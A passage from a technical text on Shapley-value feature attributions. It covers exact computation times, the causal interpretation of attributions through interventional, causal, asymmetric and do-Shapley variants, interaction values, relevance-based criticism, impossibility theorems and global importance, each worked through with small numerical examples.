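| German Credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

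For up to 20 features, going through all the subsets was faster than the method. Beyond that, the number of features was a poor guide to difficulty, since the method found no tight bounds for three other datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features.

The networks for these tables were small, with at most 64 neurons in a layer. In a separate test on the mushroom data, the running time increased only in proportion to the number of parameters as the hidden layer grew to 32,768 neurons. The larger networks had probably learned much the same simple rule as the smaller ones, so this is weaker evidence that the method scales than it seems. The activation function also affected the running time. A mushroom network with eight ReLU neurons took 25 seconds to explain exactly, while one with the smooth function tanh took 670 seconds. A network that recognizes handwritten digits took 34 seconds, with the image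 divided into 64 patches and an all-zero baseline. The patches have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but the payoff was constant across many of them.

*Verified SHAP* also compared its bounds with KernelSHAP and the tree-based estimator of Witter, Liu and Musco. On three datasets with 22 to 25 features, neither estimator reached the accuracy of the bounds before running out of memory. A single run of an estimator was much faster but gave no indication of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the estimators, because far fewer than 100 runs would give a useful standard error.

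The exact values are perhaps more useful for testing estimators on neural networks, since earlier tests with this many features had to use trees. Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP. The tree-based estimator, which had done so well on tree ensembles, performed well on some datasets and poorly on others, so its earlier results are a weak reason to choose it for a neural network.

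## Do Shapley values tell us about causes?

Suppose a model predicts that a patient probably has diabetes, and the blood glucose reading has the largest Shapley value. The patient could take this to mean that the reading raised the model's estimate, that high glucose causes diabetes, or that lowering the reading would cure the disease. The first interpretation is about what caused the model's output, the second is about what causes the outcome in the world, and the third is about what a person should change to get a different result. Marginal Shapley values explain only the model's output.

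### Interventions on the model's inputs

Judea Pearl's theory of causality distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. Setting a value is an intervention, which Pearl writes with the operator $do$. In the loan data where postcode always matches income, applicants from the listed postcodes have an average score of 65, because all of them have a high income. But if a clerk changed every applicant's postcode entry to 1 and left the rest of the file alone, the average score would stay at 45:

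$$E[f \mid c = 1] = 65 \qquad E[f \mid do(c = 1)] = 45$$

The intervention overrides whatever normally determines the postcode entry, so the entry no longer carries any information about income.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply this idea to the model itself. They separate a person's true features from the entries that someone feeds into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an analyst can change an entry without changing the person. The entries cause the output, because the software computes the output from them, and changing one entry does not change another. If the analyst sets the entries in $S$, the others therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

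$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$$

The right-hand side is the payoff that defines marginal Shapley values. These values are therefore averages of the effects of interventions on the model's inputs, which is why they are called "interventional". The argument requires no causal model of the world, because the result is the same however the true features influence one another. Sarpong and Commey point out that it assumes one can set each feature independently. This is always possible for the entries in a data file, but rarely for the actual features of the people those entries describe.

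Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, and that the marginal expectation, which their software used as an approximation, was the right one. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately, as Aas and colleagues had done.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and rejects conditional values when features are correlated. With two features, the conditional values are the average of two causal explanations, one in which the first feature influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. Rozenfeld objects that this treats correlation as causation. The average follows directly from the definition, because each causal explanation uses one order of arrival and a Shapley value averages over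 both. The objection is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects, but it does not rule out using them to measure how informative a feature is.

### From the model to the world

Janzing and colleagues state that the output in their argument is the number the software computes, not a property of the external world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* with ice cream sales, which predict drownings but do not cause them.

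Suppose half of all days are hot, with two drownings each, and the other half are cool, with none. Ice cream sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days. A model that uses only sales predicts 1.8 drownings for a day with high sales. The average prediction is 1, so high sales get a Shapley value of +0.8. If the analyst adds temperature to the model, it predicts 2 drownings for a hot day with high sales. Temperature then gets +1 and sales get 0. Both explanations are correct for their models. Hot weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes sales and drownings rise together, and the Shapley value of sales depends on whether the model includes temperature.

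Cheng and colleagues worked out when the effect of changing a model's input does indicate a direct cause in the world. They consider the average effect of switching one feature from 0 to 1 with the others held fixed, which is simpler than a Shapley value. This effect is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome, and only for them, under four conditions:

- the model reproduces the outcome's true probabilities exactly;
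- the independences in the data match those in the causal structure;
- no relevant variable is missing;
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome.

If a direct cause is missing from the data, Cheng and colleagues accept a feature that it influences as a proxy, so ice cream sales would pass their test if the data didn't include the weather. That may be reasonable for judging whether a model has picked up a real mechanism, but it doesn't help anyone prevent drownings. If the missing cause has no observed proxy, they advise against any causal interpretation.

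Lundberg himself has warned against reading SHAP values as effects. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article he wrote with Dillon, LaRiviere and others in the SHAP documentation, describes how tempting it is to assume that SHAP can show decision makers which features to manipulate. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) also lists unjustified causal interpretations among common mistakes.

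Shapley's rule can still help with causal questions if the payoff is a causal quantity. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) defines the payoff as the confounding bias under each choice of variables to adjust for, and divides that bias among the variables. Ordinary SHAP values for a model that predicts who receives a treatment would not show how much each variable contributes to the bias, because a variable can strongly predict treatment without directly affecting the outcome.

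### A useful predictor with no effect

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Of these patients, 15% have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to the disease.

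Breakfast alone therefore gives no information about diabetes, but it is very informative together with the glucose reading, because a large breakfast can also cause a high reading. For a reading of 133, the probability of diabetes is 96% after a breakfast of 40, 47% after one of 60 and 3% after one of 80, so an accurate model has to use the breakfast.

For the patient with a breakfast of 80, the prediction is about 12 percentage points below the average. The breakfast's conditional Shapley value is −12 points and its marginal value is about −24. Both values correctly describe the model, which lowers its estimate because of the breakfast. But a reader who took them as statements about health would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

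Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, even though food intake and diabetes are independent in the whole population. This problem is common in diagnosis, where the disease causes many of the measurements. In a second example with artificial data, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values are mostly negative because the model also uses the two sugar measurements.

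### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Marginal values also omit causes that work through other features. If a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season, the season gets zero, although it largely determines the temperature. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include such effects by defining the payoff as

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

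This looks the same as Janzing and colleagues' formula, but the intervention is now in a causal model of the world, where setting the season also changes the likely temperature. A feature that joins a coalition can then have two effects. Its direct effect is the change in output when the predictive model receives the feature's actual value and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. Its indirect effect, which marginal values leave out, is the further change when setting the feature shifts that distribution.

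Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to use causal knowledge. They keep the conditional payoffs but drop the symmetry axiom, averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. They argue that if one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit instead of the equal shares that symmetry would require. They also describe putting effects first, for analysts who prefer to credit immediate causes.

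An example from Heskes and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows how these methods differ. The model is $f = 10x_2$, so it ignores $x_1$. Both features have a mean of zero, and the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $0.5x_1$. The prediction to explain is 30, for the input $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the average prediction is 0.

The payoff is 0 for the empty set and 30 for any coalition that includes $x_2$. Only the payoff of $x_1$ alone is in question. It is 10 if knowing or setting $x_1 = 2$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 1, and 0 if it does not. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets this payoff and $x_2$ gets the rest of the 30. If $x_2$ comes first, it gets all 30. Three answers are therefore possible:

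| Payoff of $x_1$ alone | Orders used | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | both | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | only $x_1$ first | 10 | 20 |

All of the credit given to $x_1$ is an indirect effect. Whether $x_1$ deserves any credit depends on why the two features are correlated. In a chain, $x_1$ influences $x_2$, as when season ($x_1$) affects temperature ($x_2$). In a fork, $x_2$ influences both $x_1$ and the outcome, as when season ($x_2$) affects temperature ($x_1$) and hotel bookings. With a confounder, a hidden variable influences both features, as when a genetic predisposition contributes to both obesity and sleep apnoea. In a cycle, the features influence each other, which may also be true of obesity and sleep apnoea.

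| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) |
| Conditional | (5, 25) | (5, 25) | (5, 25) | (5, 25) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (10, 20) | (0, 30) | (5, 25) | (5, 25) |
| Causal | (5, 25) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (5, 25) |
| Asymmetric causal | (10, 20) | (0, 30) | (0, 30) | (5, 25) |

Neither the marginal nor the conditional values change across the four structures. The asymmetric method of Frye and colleagues, in the third row, distinguishes the chain from the fork. But it gives $x_1$ credit when the features share a confounder, even though setting $x_1$ would leave $x_2$ unchanged. The two causal methods avoid this mistake. The cycle is an exception to Rozenfeld's objection, because conditional values have a causal interpretation when the features influence each other.

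For the chain, Heskes and colleagues say that the choice between (5, 25) and (10, 20) depends on the context. The answer (10, 20) splits the value of $x_2$ into the 1 we expect given $x_1$ and the 2 we don't, which makes sense when causes clearly precede effects in time. The answer (5, 25) also considers the order in which someone sets the temperature before the season.

One test compared marginal, causal and asymmetric Shapley values on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using two days in 2012 with a temperature of about 13 °C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. The marginal values were almost the same for both days and mainly credited the temperature. But 13 °C is cold for October and warm for December, and the causal values reflected this by crediting both season and temperature. The asymmetric values mostly credited the season.

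Changing the order can change the ranking considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Most of this comes from features such as occupation, working hours and marital status, which sex helps to predict. Because the method uses conditional payoffs, we can call this an effect of sex only if the correlations are not explained by a hidden common cause or by the way the sample was selected.

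### Objections to a fixed order

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change completely because of an arrow that makes no difference. Their example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when only one feature is known. When the output is 1, each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/4.

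Suppose the analyst adds an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ with a causal strength of zero. The data and the model don't change, but $x_1$ must now come first. It adds nothing, so it gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1/2. If the arrow points the other way, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. Symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each. Kumar and colleagues also consider it a serious limitation that asymmetric values depend so heavily on what the analyst already knows.

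Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, propose solving this by treating the arrows of the causal graph as the players. Their method, DAG-SHAP, separates a feature's direct influence on the output from its influence on other features. The arrows from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the output can then come in either order, even if $x_1$ influences $x_2$, so both features can share in a joint effect. Sun and colleagues also split a feature's value into the part that comes from its causes and the part that is its own. In the chain example, $x_2 = 3$ consists of 1 from $x_1$ and 2 of its own, which supports the answer (10, 20).

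They prove that DAG-SHAP is the only method with four properties that they consider essential. Two of these, externality and exogeneity, nearly describe the method itself, so the proof is unlikely to persuade anyone who prefers to divide the credit among features differently. The method also requires a graph without cycles, which excludes cases like obesity and sleep apnoea, where each can worsen the other.

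### Where the causal graph comes from

The chain, fork, confounder and cycle in the example all produce the same distribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no amount of data on these two features can show which row of possible answers applies. The analyst needs outside knowledge to choose the row.

A complete causal graph is rarely available, so the method of Heskes and colleagues requires less information. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states for each group whether its remaining correlations come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. For the bicycle data, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. If all the features are in one group, the method gives marginal values when the analyst attributes their correlations to a hidden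 common cause, and conditional values when the analyst attributes them to mutual influence.

Other researchers try to infer the graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent given others, and then weights the attributions by the estimated strength of each causal path. Bucur (2025), a co-author of the causal method, lists an extension that uses DirectLiNGAM, which can determine the arrows' directions if the relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. Such assumptions may be wrong, and a single reversed arrow can turn (0, 30) into (10, 20). An analyst who is unsure of the graph should compute the values for each plausible version and report how much they differ.

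### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Even with a correct graph, causal Shapley values explain only the model's output. For the patient with a breakfast of 80 and a glucose reading of 133, they still give the breakfast about −23 percentage points. The table compares the methods for this patient, in rounded percentage points.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −24 | +13 |
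| Conditional | −12 | +1 |
| Causal | −23 | +11 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +1 |

The do-Shapley value replaces the model's output with the real outcome $Y$, so its payoff is $E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes in this example, so both get zero. These values are correct about causes, but they do not help a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate the disease.

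Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, is meant for that doctor. To measure a feature's contribution, it observes that feature but sets the others by intervention:

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)]$$

Setting the glucose reading breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer seems protective. But the two values no longer satisfy efficiency, because they add up to about +1 while the prediction is 12 points below average.

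The same difficulty arises whenever a model uses an effect of the outcome as a feature. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a chain in which $X$ causes $M$ and $M$ causes $Y$, with a model that predicts $M$ from $X$ and $Y$. For a prediction 0.5 above average, the conditional Shapley value of $Y$ is about 0.19 and its causal Shapley value is 0.125. Using interventions reduces $Y$'s share but does not remove it, because the model uses $Y$ to make the prediction.

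Estimating do-Shapley values is harder than explaining a model, because the analyst cannot set real-world variables to chosen values the way one sets a model's inputs. The original approach derives a separate formula for each subset of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) instead trains one causal model of all the variables and uses it for every subset. Some effects cannot be determined from observational data even when the causal graph is known, but *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* shows that checking each feature on its own is enough to detect this problem.

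### What should a person change?

As the loan example has already shown, an attribution does not tell a refused applicant what a particular change would achieve. It can even point in the wrong direction, as Kumar and colleagues show with a one-feature model:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$$

The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and the Shapley value is +2. Raising $x$ to 2 would lower the score to 1, and no change to $x$ would bring the score above 2, although the positive Shapley value and above-average $x$ might suggest that a higher $x$ would help.

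A counterfactual explanation shows more directly what a person could do, because it identifies a change that would produce the desired output. Suppose the lender's cut-off is again 50. An applicant with neither a high income nor a clean record would be approved with a high income alone, but not with a clean record alone. The counterfactual explanation is "with a high income, you would have been approved". Relative to an equal mix of approved applicants with and without a clean record, the Shapley values are −35 for income and −10 for the record. From these values, the applicant might conclude that a clean record would help, but could not tell that the lender would still refuse them. Some counterfactual methods consider only features that a person can change. If this applicant cannot raise their income, those methods would find no change that leads to approval.

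However, a counterfactual explanation of this kind also describes only the model. The model predicts a 47% risk for the patient with a glucose reading of 133 and a breakfast of 60. If the patient falsely reports a breakfast of 80, the prediction drops to 3%. If the patient actually eats 20 more, the reading rises by 8, to 141, and the prediction stays at 47%. The patient's chance of having diabetes is the same in both cases. To predict how real changes would affect the score, an adviser needs to know how the features influence one another. Predicting how they would affect the patient's health also requires knowing what causes the disease.

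## What can a correct Shapley value fail to show about a model?

Different models can have the same explanation, even if an analyst computes the Shapley values exactly and everyone accepts the value function. Suppose a second lender uses the formula $20 + 40a + 20b$, which has no interaction. This formula gives our applicant the same score as the original lender, 80. Against the baseline (0,0,0), the Shapley values are also the same, 40 for income and 20 for the clean record. But an applicant with only a high income gets 50 points from the original lender and 60 from the second. A game with 20 features has more than a million payoffs, and the Shapley values reduce them to 20 numbers.

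### Products and interaction values

Kumar and colleagues give an example where this reduction removes almost everything of interest. The model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with a mean of zero. If any feature is absent, averaging over its possible values makes the payoff zero. Only the full set has a nonzero payoff, so every feature gets the same share, $f(x)/d$, whatever its value.

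If a model multiplies three features with the values 10, 2 and 1, the output is 20, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 6.67. Raising the first feature by 1 would add 2 to the output, raising the second by 1 would add 10, and raising the third by 1 would add 20. The Shapley values don't show this tenfold difference. Kumar and colleagues therefore call them uninformative, which is fair if the reader wants to know which change would have the largest effect. But the equal shares do reflect the fact that replacing any one value with its average of zero would reduce the output to zero.

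Interaction values are a partial remedy. They measure how much more two features add together than they add separately. For a coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, this joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The Shapley interaction value is a weighted average of the joint effect over all such coalitions:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

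The weights are those Shapley's formula would use if $i$ and $j$ were a single player. For the original loan score, the joint effect of income and the clean record is 80 − 50 − 30 + 20 = 20, with or without the postcode, so their interaction value is 20. An analyst can subtract half of this from each feature's Shapley value and report the rest as the feature's main effect. This recovers the coefficients in the lender's formula. The second lender's main effects would be 40 and 20, with no interaction, so the two models no longer look the same.

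Pairwise interaction values cannot correctly describe the product of three features. The joint effect of any two features is 0 when the third is absent and 20 when it is present, so each pair has an average interaction value of 10, split equally between its two features. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so subtracting its two shares of 5 from its Shapley value of 6.67 leaves a main effect of −3.33. This negative number is misleading because revealing a single feature never changes the average output. The correct description is a joint effect of 20 for all three features, with no main effects or pairwise interactions.

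To be sure of finding such effects, an analyst has to include a term for every subset of features, as in the decomposition that Shapley used to prove uniqueness. With 20 features, that means more than a million terms, including 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the explanation is as large as the game it was meant to summarize. In practice, people stop at pairs and accept that the result may misrepresent larger interactions.

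Even the complete list of terms would not show that the third feature has ten times the effect of the first, because the inputs (10, 2, 1), (1, 2, 10) and (4, 5, 1) all have the same eight payoffs, 20 for the full set and 0 for the rest. The analyst loses the information about small changes when turning the model into a game, before applying Shapley's rule.

### Features that a prediction does not need

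Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with logical explanations. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from sufficient sets of features, meaning that fixing those features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would end that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

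A small classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows how the two approaches can conflict. We can think of it as an alarm that rings only when it is switched on and exactly one of three doors is open. The output is 1 if it rings and 0 if it does not. At the moment, the alarm is on but silent, because all three doors are closed. The closed doors guarantee silence whether the alarm is on or off. Knowing that two of them are closed is not enough, even if we also know that the alarm is on, because the third could be open. The doors are therefore relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

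For the Shapley values, assume that all 16 combinations of doors and switch are equally likely. Finding out that the alarm is on doubles the chance of ringing, unless we already know that all the doors are closed:

| Doors known to be closed | Chance of ringing, switch unknown | Chance of ringing, switch known to be on | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
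| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley's rule gives the four rows equal weight, so the switch gets 11/64, or about 0.17. The attributions must add up to the output minus the average, 0 − 3/16 = −3/16, so each door gets about −0.12. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest attribution in absolute terms.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that such a ranking would lead people to examine the wrong features. They prove that classifiers with this defect exist for every number of features from four upwards. They also show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. How common these conflicts are is less clear. Their earlier search through small Boolean functions suggested that they are not unusual, but the minimum numbers that they can prove for larger functions are, in their own words, "fairly loose". (They disclose that NeurIPS, the conference that published Lundberg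 and Lee's paper, rejected the *Refutation* in 2023.)

One could object that these classifiers are artificial, since they treat class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, therefore extended the argument to regression models. They start with a function of two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
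|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and the first feature alone guarantees it. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0. Revealing the first feature raises the expected output from 0 to 1 if the second is still unknown, and lowers it from 2 to 1 if the second is already known. These changes cancel, so the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0, while the second gets 1 even though it is irrelevant to this output.

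Létoffé and colleagues then built continuous models with the same averages and therefore the same Shapley values. For these models, a set counts as sufficient if it keeps the output within a small tolerance. Some of the models are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning there is a limit on how fast the output can change, and others are smooth. Neither property prevents the problem. Because the researchers designed these models to make the contributions cancel, the examples do not show how often models trained on real data behave this way.

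### Two notions of importance

The switch's value of 0.17 is correct, because someone who knows only that the alarm is on should expect it to ring more often than average. The Shapley value measures how information about the switch changes the expected output, averaged over states of partial knowledge. Relevance depends on whether the switch is needed to guarantee the actual output once enough is known about the doors. Both are reasonable ideas of importance, and Shapley's axioms don't require them to agree.

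Huang and Marques-Silva reply that other researchers have presented Shapley values as measures of a feature's actual influence. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That is true of a null player, but the switch is not one, because it determines whether the alarm rings when exactly one door is open. Huang and Marques-Silva's criticism applies to readers who take a nonzero value to mean that the prediction depended on the feature, or a zero to mean that it did not. The second reading is more dangerous, since the first feature in the regression example fully determines the output and still gets zero.

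A set of features is not sufficient if the prediction changes in even one of a million combinations of the other features' values, so a feature can be relevant solely because of that one combination. Relevance also doesn't measure how far or in which direction a feature moves the output.

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) now accept Shapley's rule and blame only the value function. They propose new value functions that avoid the known conflicts with relevance. They also aim to obtain a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies Shapley's rule to voting. In a vote, a coalition's payoff is 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 otherwise. The natural counterpart for a prediction is a payoff of 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 otherwise.

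This payoff restores the agreement between Shapley values and relevance. Suppose that adding an irrelevant feature to a set made the set sufficient. The enlarged set would then contain a minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so the original set must already have been sufficient. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes the payoff, which makes it a null player with a value of 0. A relevant feature gets a positive value because removing it from a minimal sufficient set changes the payoff from 1 to 0. With this payoff, each closed door gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. In the regression example, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.

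The drawback of this agreement is that the attributions now divide a guarantee instead of the prediction, so they no longer show how many points a feature added to a score or whether it raised or lowered the score. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* also describes a simple change to the existing SHAP software that removes some of the conflicts with almost no loss of speed.

### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby inputs

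People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if one feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. The paper proves that, for a broad range of models, such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing.

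Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose the feature's value is 5 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be $f(5) - f(0)$, and this difference contains no information about the model's behaviour around 5. The three models below consist of straight-line pieces:

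| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 5 | Between 4 and 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | rises by 1 per unit | +5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | falls by 1 per unit | +5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | rises by 1 per unit | −5 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but raising the feature slightly has opposite effects on their outputs. Models A and C behave identically near the explained input but have opposite attributions. The construction also works with more features, because a model can ignore all but one of them. Linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

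The general theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units easily satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, because their behaviour near an input determines their behaviour everywhere.

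Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a test between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models where the output rises, and its sensitivity is the lowest across all models where the output falls. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 for specificity and 1 for sensitivity, so the total is 1 in each case. They prove that no test based only on the attributions can have a higher total.

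Specificity and sensitivity measure the worst case, so the theorem does not imply that Shapley values are usually as bad as a coin toss. For the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a simple family of polynomials with randomly drawn coefficients and prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For each test case, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed much. In almost every experiment, attributions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results little better than chance. On the tabular data, simpler local methods such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the explained input) sometimes did much better. On the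 images, every method was close to chance. The image results are weaker evidence against exact Shapley values, because the SHAP software hid whole groups of pixels while the test changed one pixel at a time.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents the theorem as unsurprising, since a sum of separate effects cannot describe a highly non-linear model. It proves that attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the prediction to groups of features instead. Its contrast between highly non-linear models and simple functions is a little unfair, because models A and B are about as simple as a non-linear model can be.

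### Asking the model directly

Users can often answer a specific question about a model by running it. The lender can find out what the score would be with a different income by changing the income and running the formula again. An analyst can test whether a feature matters within some range by trying random values in that range and seeing whether the output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how well this works if the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature. Suppose the analyst wants to detect changes in the output of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's value. The test never reports an effect that is not there, and with $n$ model runs, its guaranteed chance of finding a real one is

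$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a change of 0.01 in the output and a range of 0.05, five runs give about a 92% chance of success. The number of runs needed rises exponentially if several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would take about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%. Direct queries therefore suit narrow questions that the user has chosen in advance.

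For small enough changes to the input, the gradient shows how the prediction changes with a single calculation. Another option is to keep Shapley values but choose a baseline close to the explained input. In the one-feature example, a baseline of 4.9 gives an attribution of +0.1 for models A and C, whose predictions are rising there, and −0.1 for model B, whose prediction is falling. An attribution compares the input with the baseline, so a distant baseline cannot be expected to show how the model behaves near the input.

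### Averaging over many cases

Analysts also combine the explanations of many predictions to rank the features of a whole model. The usual measure of global importance is the average absolute Shapley value over $m$ cases:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|\phi_i^{(k)}\right|$$

Here $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for case $k$. The table applies it to the original loan formula, with the four kinds of applicant equally common and also serving as the background dataset:

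| Applicant $(a,b)$ | Score minus average | Income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −25 | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| (0,1) | −15 | −22.5 | 7.5 |
| (1,0) | 5 | 17.5 | −12.5 |
| (1,1) | 35 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| **Average of absolute values** | **20** | **20** | **10** |

Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling, which would make both features seem unimportant. The average absolute attribution is 20 for income and 10 for the clean record. These averages no longer satisfy efficiency, since they add up to 30 while a score is on average only 20 points away from the mean score. They also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers scores, or whether its effect is concentrated in a few predictions. A feature that moves every score by 20 points has the same global importance as one that moves a tenth of the scores by 200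 and doesn't change the rest.

The ranking also describes only one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable, because such features can rank in opposite orders in equally good models.

Global importance measures how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. The calculation doesn't use the applicants' actual repayments. Suppose the lender adds $30d$ to the formula, where $d$ is 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss stored in each applicant's file. This only adds noise to the scores, but the coin toss gets an attribution of +15 or −15 for every applicant, so its global importance is 15, higher than the clean record's 10.

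Shapley values measure contributions to accuracy only if the payoff depends on accuracy, as a regression's $R^2$ does. If the payoff is the reduction in average squared error and the score is meant to predict an outcome unrelated to the coin toss, the toss gets a Shapley value of −225, because it adds $15^2$ to the error. When a feature has a large global importance but a negative contribution to accuracy on data the model has not seen, that is a warning that the model relies on noise.

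Kumar and colleagues doubt that developers can use Shapley values directly to determine whether including or excluding a feature will improve accuracy. Even when the payoff is based on accuracy, the Shapley value doesn't show this, because it averages the feature's contribution over every set of other features, while the developer has one particular set in mind. Suppose two columns are identical and a regression has an $R^2$ of 0.6 with either or both of them, but 0 with neither. Each column has a Shapley value of 0.3, although dropping one would leave $R^2$ unchanged and dropping both would reduce it by 0.6.

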